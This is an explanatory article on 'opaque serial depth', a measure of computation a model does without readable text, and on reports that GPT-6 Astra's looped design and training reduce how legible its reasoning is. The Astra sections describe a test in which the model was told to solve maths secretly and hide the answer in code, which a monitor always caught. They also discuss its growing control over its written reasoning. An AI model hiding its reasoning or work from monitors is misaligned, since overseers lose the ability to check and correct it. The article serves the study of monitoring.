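Loops add computation that nobody can read as text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed a measure of how much of this computation a design allows. The measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computations that does not pass through something readable, such as a written token.

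Researchers disagree about what counts as a layer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth in basic operations instead. Adding or multiplying two numbers has a depth of 1, as does applying a simple function to one number. Adding n numbers in pairs has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Strictly, the depth of a computation is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that would produce the same result. That circuit is usually impossible to find, so in practice the calculation gives an upper limit on the depth.

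One of their examples is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply (1), apply a function (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four products (2), apply a function (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four products (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

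If this network ran its second hidden layer eight times, its opaque serial depth would be 2 + 8 × 4 + 3 = 37. If it instead wrote a readable result after each full pass and read it back in, the depth would stay at 9 no matter how many passes it made.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper limit ranges from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. These figures barely depend on the length of the text, because each written token ends the opaque chain. If a model uses continuous thoughts that nobody can read, the depth of one pass is multiplied by the number of thoughts.

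Opaque serial depth depends on a judgement about what text is readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard that an auditor can apply before training begins. Roughly, text counts as readable if the model first learnt to produce it by imitating human material, even if later training makes it harder to follow. In a web version of this work, Redwood Research estimates that no open model that reasons in text has an opaque serial depth above 17,000.

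Opaque serial depth limits what a model can compute without writing, but training determines how much of that capacity the model uses. Stepwise internalisation, for example, leaves the depth unchanged because the finished model has the same layers. A model can therefore get better at answering without written steps even if its design stays the same.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* had reported that a new technique improved the model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source who knew about Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth, according to Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026).

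OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this. He replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of loops to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026). Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. A week after the report, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still described the details as rumours.

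If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from a model that could do all its reasoning internally. Judging the effect of a new design, however, requires comparing Astra's depth with that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than GPT-4. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, depth may have more than doubled from Sol to Astra. Redwood Research notes that even a doubling would equal years of growth in the depth of ordinary models.

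OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more tasks with reasoning switched off than earlier models could. These include tasks that require an immediate number, where it cannot write its working in the answer or in commands to other programs.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics in a single forward pass at 30.9 minutes, meaning that Astra could solve half of the problems that take people that long. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

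OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also states that Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Architecture or general ability

The rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about three doublings. Redwood Research's earlier study of 43 benchmarks found that horizons without written steps doubled roughly once a year, and at that rate the rise would have taken about three years. The two studies used different problems, but the difference is large enough to suggest that something besides steady progress contributed. The cause could be a new architecture or changes in training, and the possible leak of test problems could account for part of the rise.

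Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. A deeper model can do longer chains of calculation before its first word, so it has less need to write them down.

Pachocki has argued that monitoring may become more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI's main evidence concerns a related ability: how well the model can control what it writes in its chain of thought when a user instructs it to. The company is "quite confident" that architecture changes do not explain the increase in this ability. It found that the ability grew during reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights but not its architecture.

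This is reasonable evidence that training contributed, but it doesn't rule out a role for depth. OpenAI also found that control over written reasoning rises with the ability to work without it. If loops gave Astra more capacity for internal computation, reinforcement learning may have taught the model to use it, and both abilities would have grown during training. OpenAI's statement covers only control over the text, not the longer time horizon.

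To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could train a version of Astra without loops on the same data, as Geiping and colleagues did with their much smaller model, and test both versions without written reasoning. A cheaper test would be to vary the number of loops in the finished model, if its design allows that. If the time horizon fell sharply with fewer loops, that would show that the model depends on them, but a model trained without loops might still have learnt to reason in another way.

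Many of Astra's critics worried less about the model itself than about what other developers might do next. Several experts told Kahn they feared Astra would set a precedent for models with many more loops.

### What Astra still has to write

Astra still writes long reasoning for hard problems. In one test, OpenAI selected mathematics problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens to solve. OpenAI asked Astra to solve them secretly during a programming task and hide the numerical answer in its code. Astra solved some of the problems, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions always detected the extra mathematics. Astra could not do all of the work internally, even when asked to hide it.

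OpenAI chose these problems because they need written reasoning, so the test does not show how common such problems are. It does show that Astra needs written steps for fewer problems than Sol did, but still needs them for some. A problem that takes a strong student 20 minutes may now fit into one pass, but a longer one still requires written steps.

The case is weaker evidence about what training alone can achieve. If the reports are right, Astra differs from its predecessor in both design and training, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed. The published figures also don't include Astra's accuracy on the same problems with no written steps and with full steps, so readers can't calculate how much of the gap between the two has been closed. OpenAI has no plans to offer users the mode without reasoning, so outsiders would find it difficult to make that comparison.
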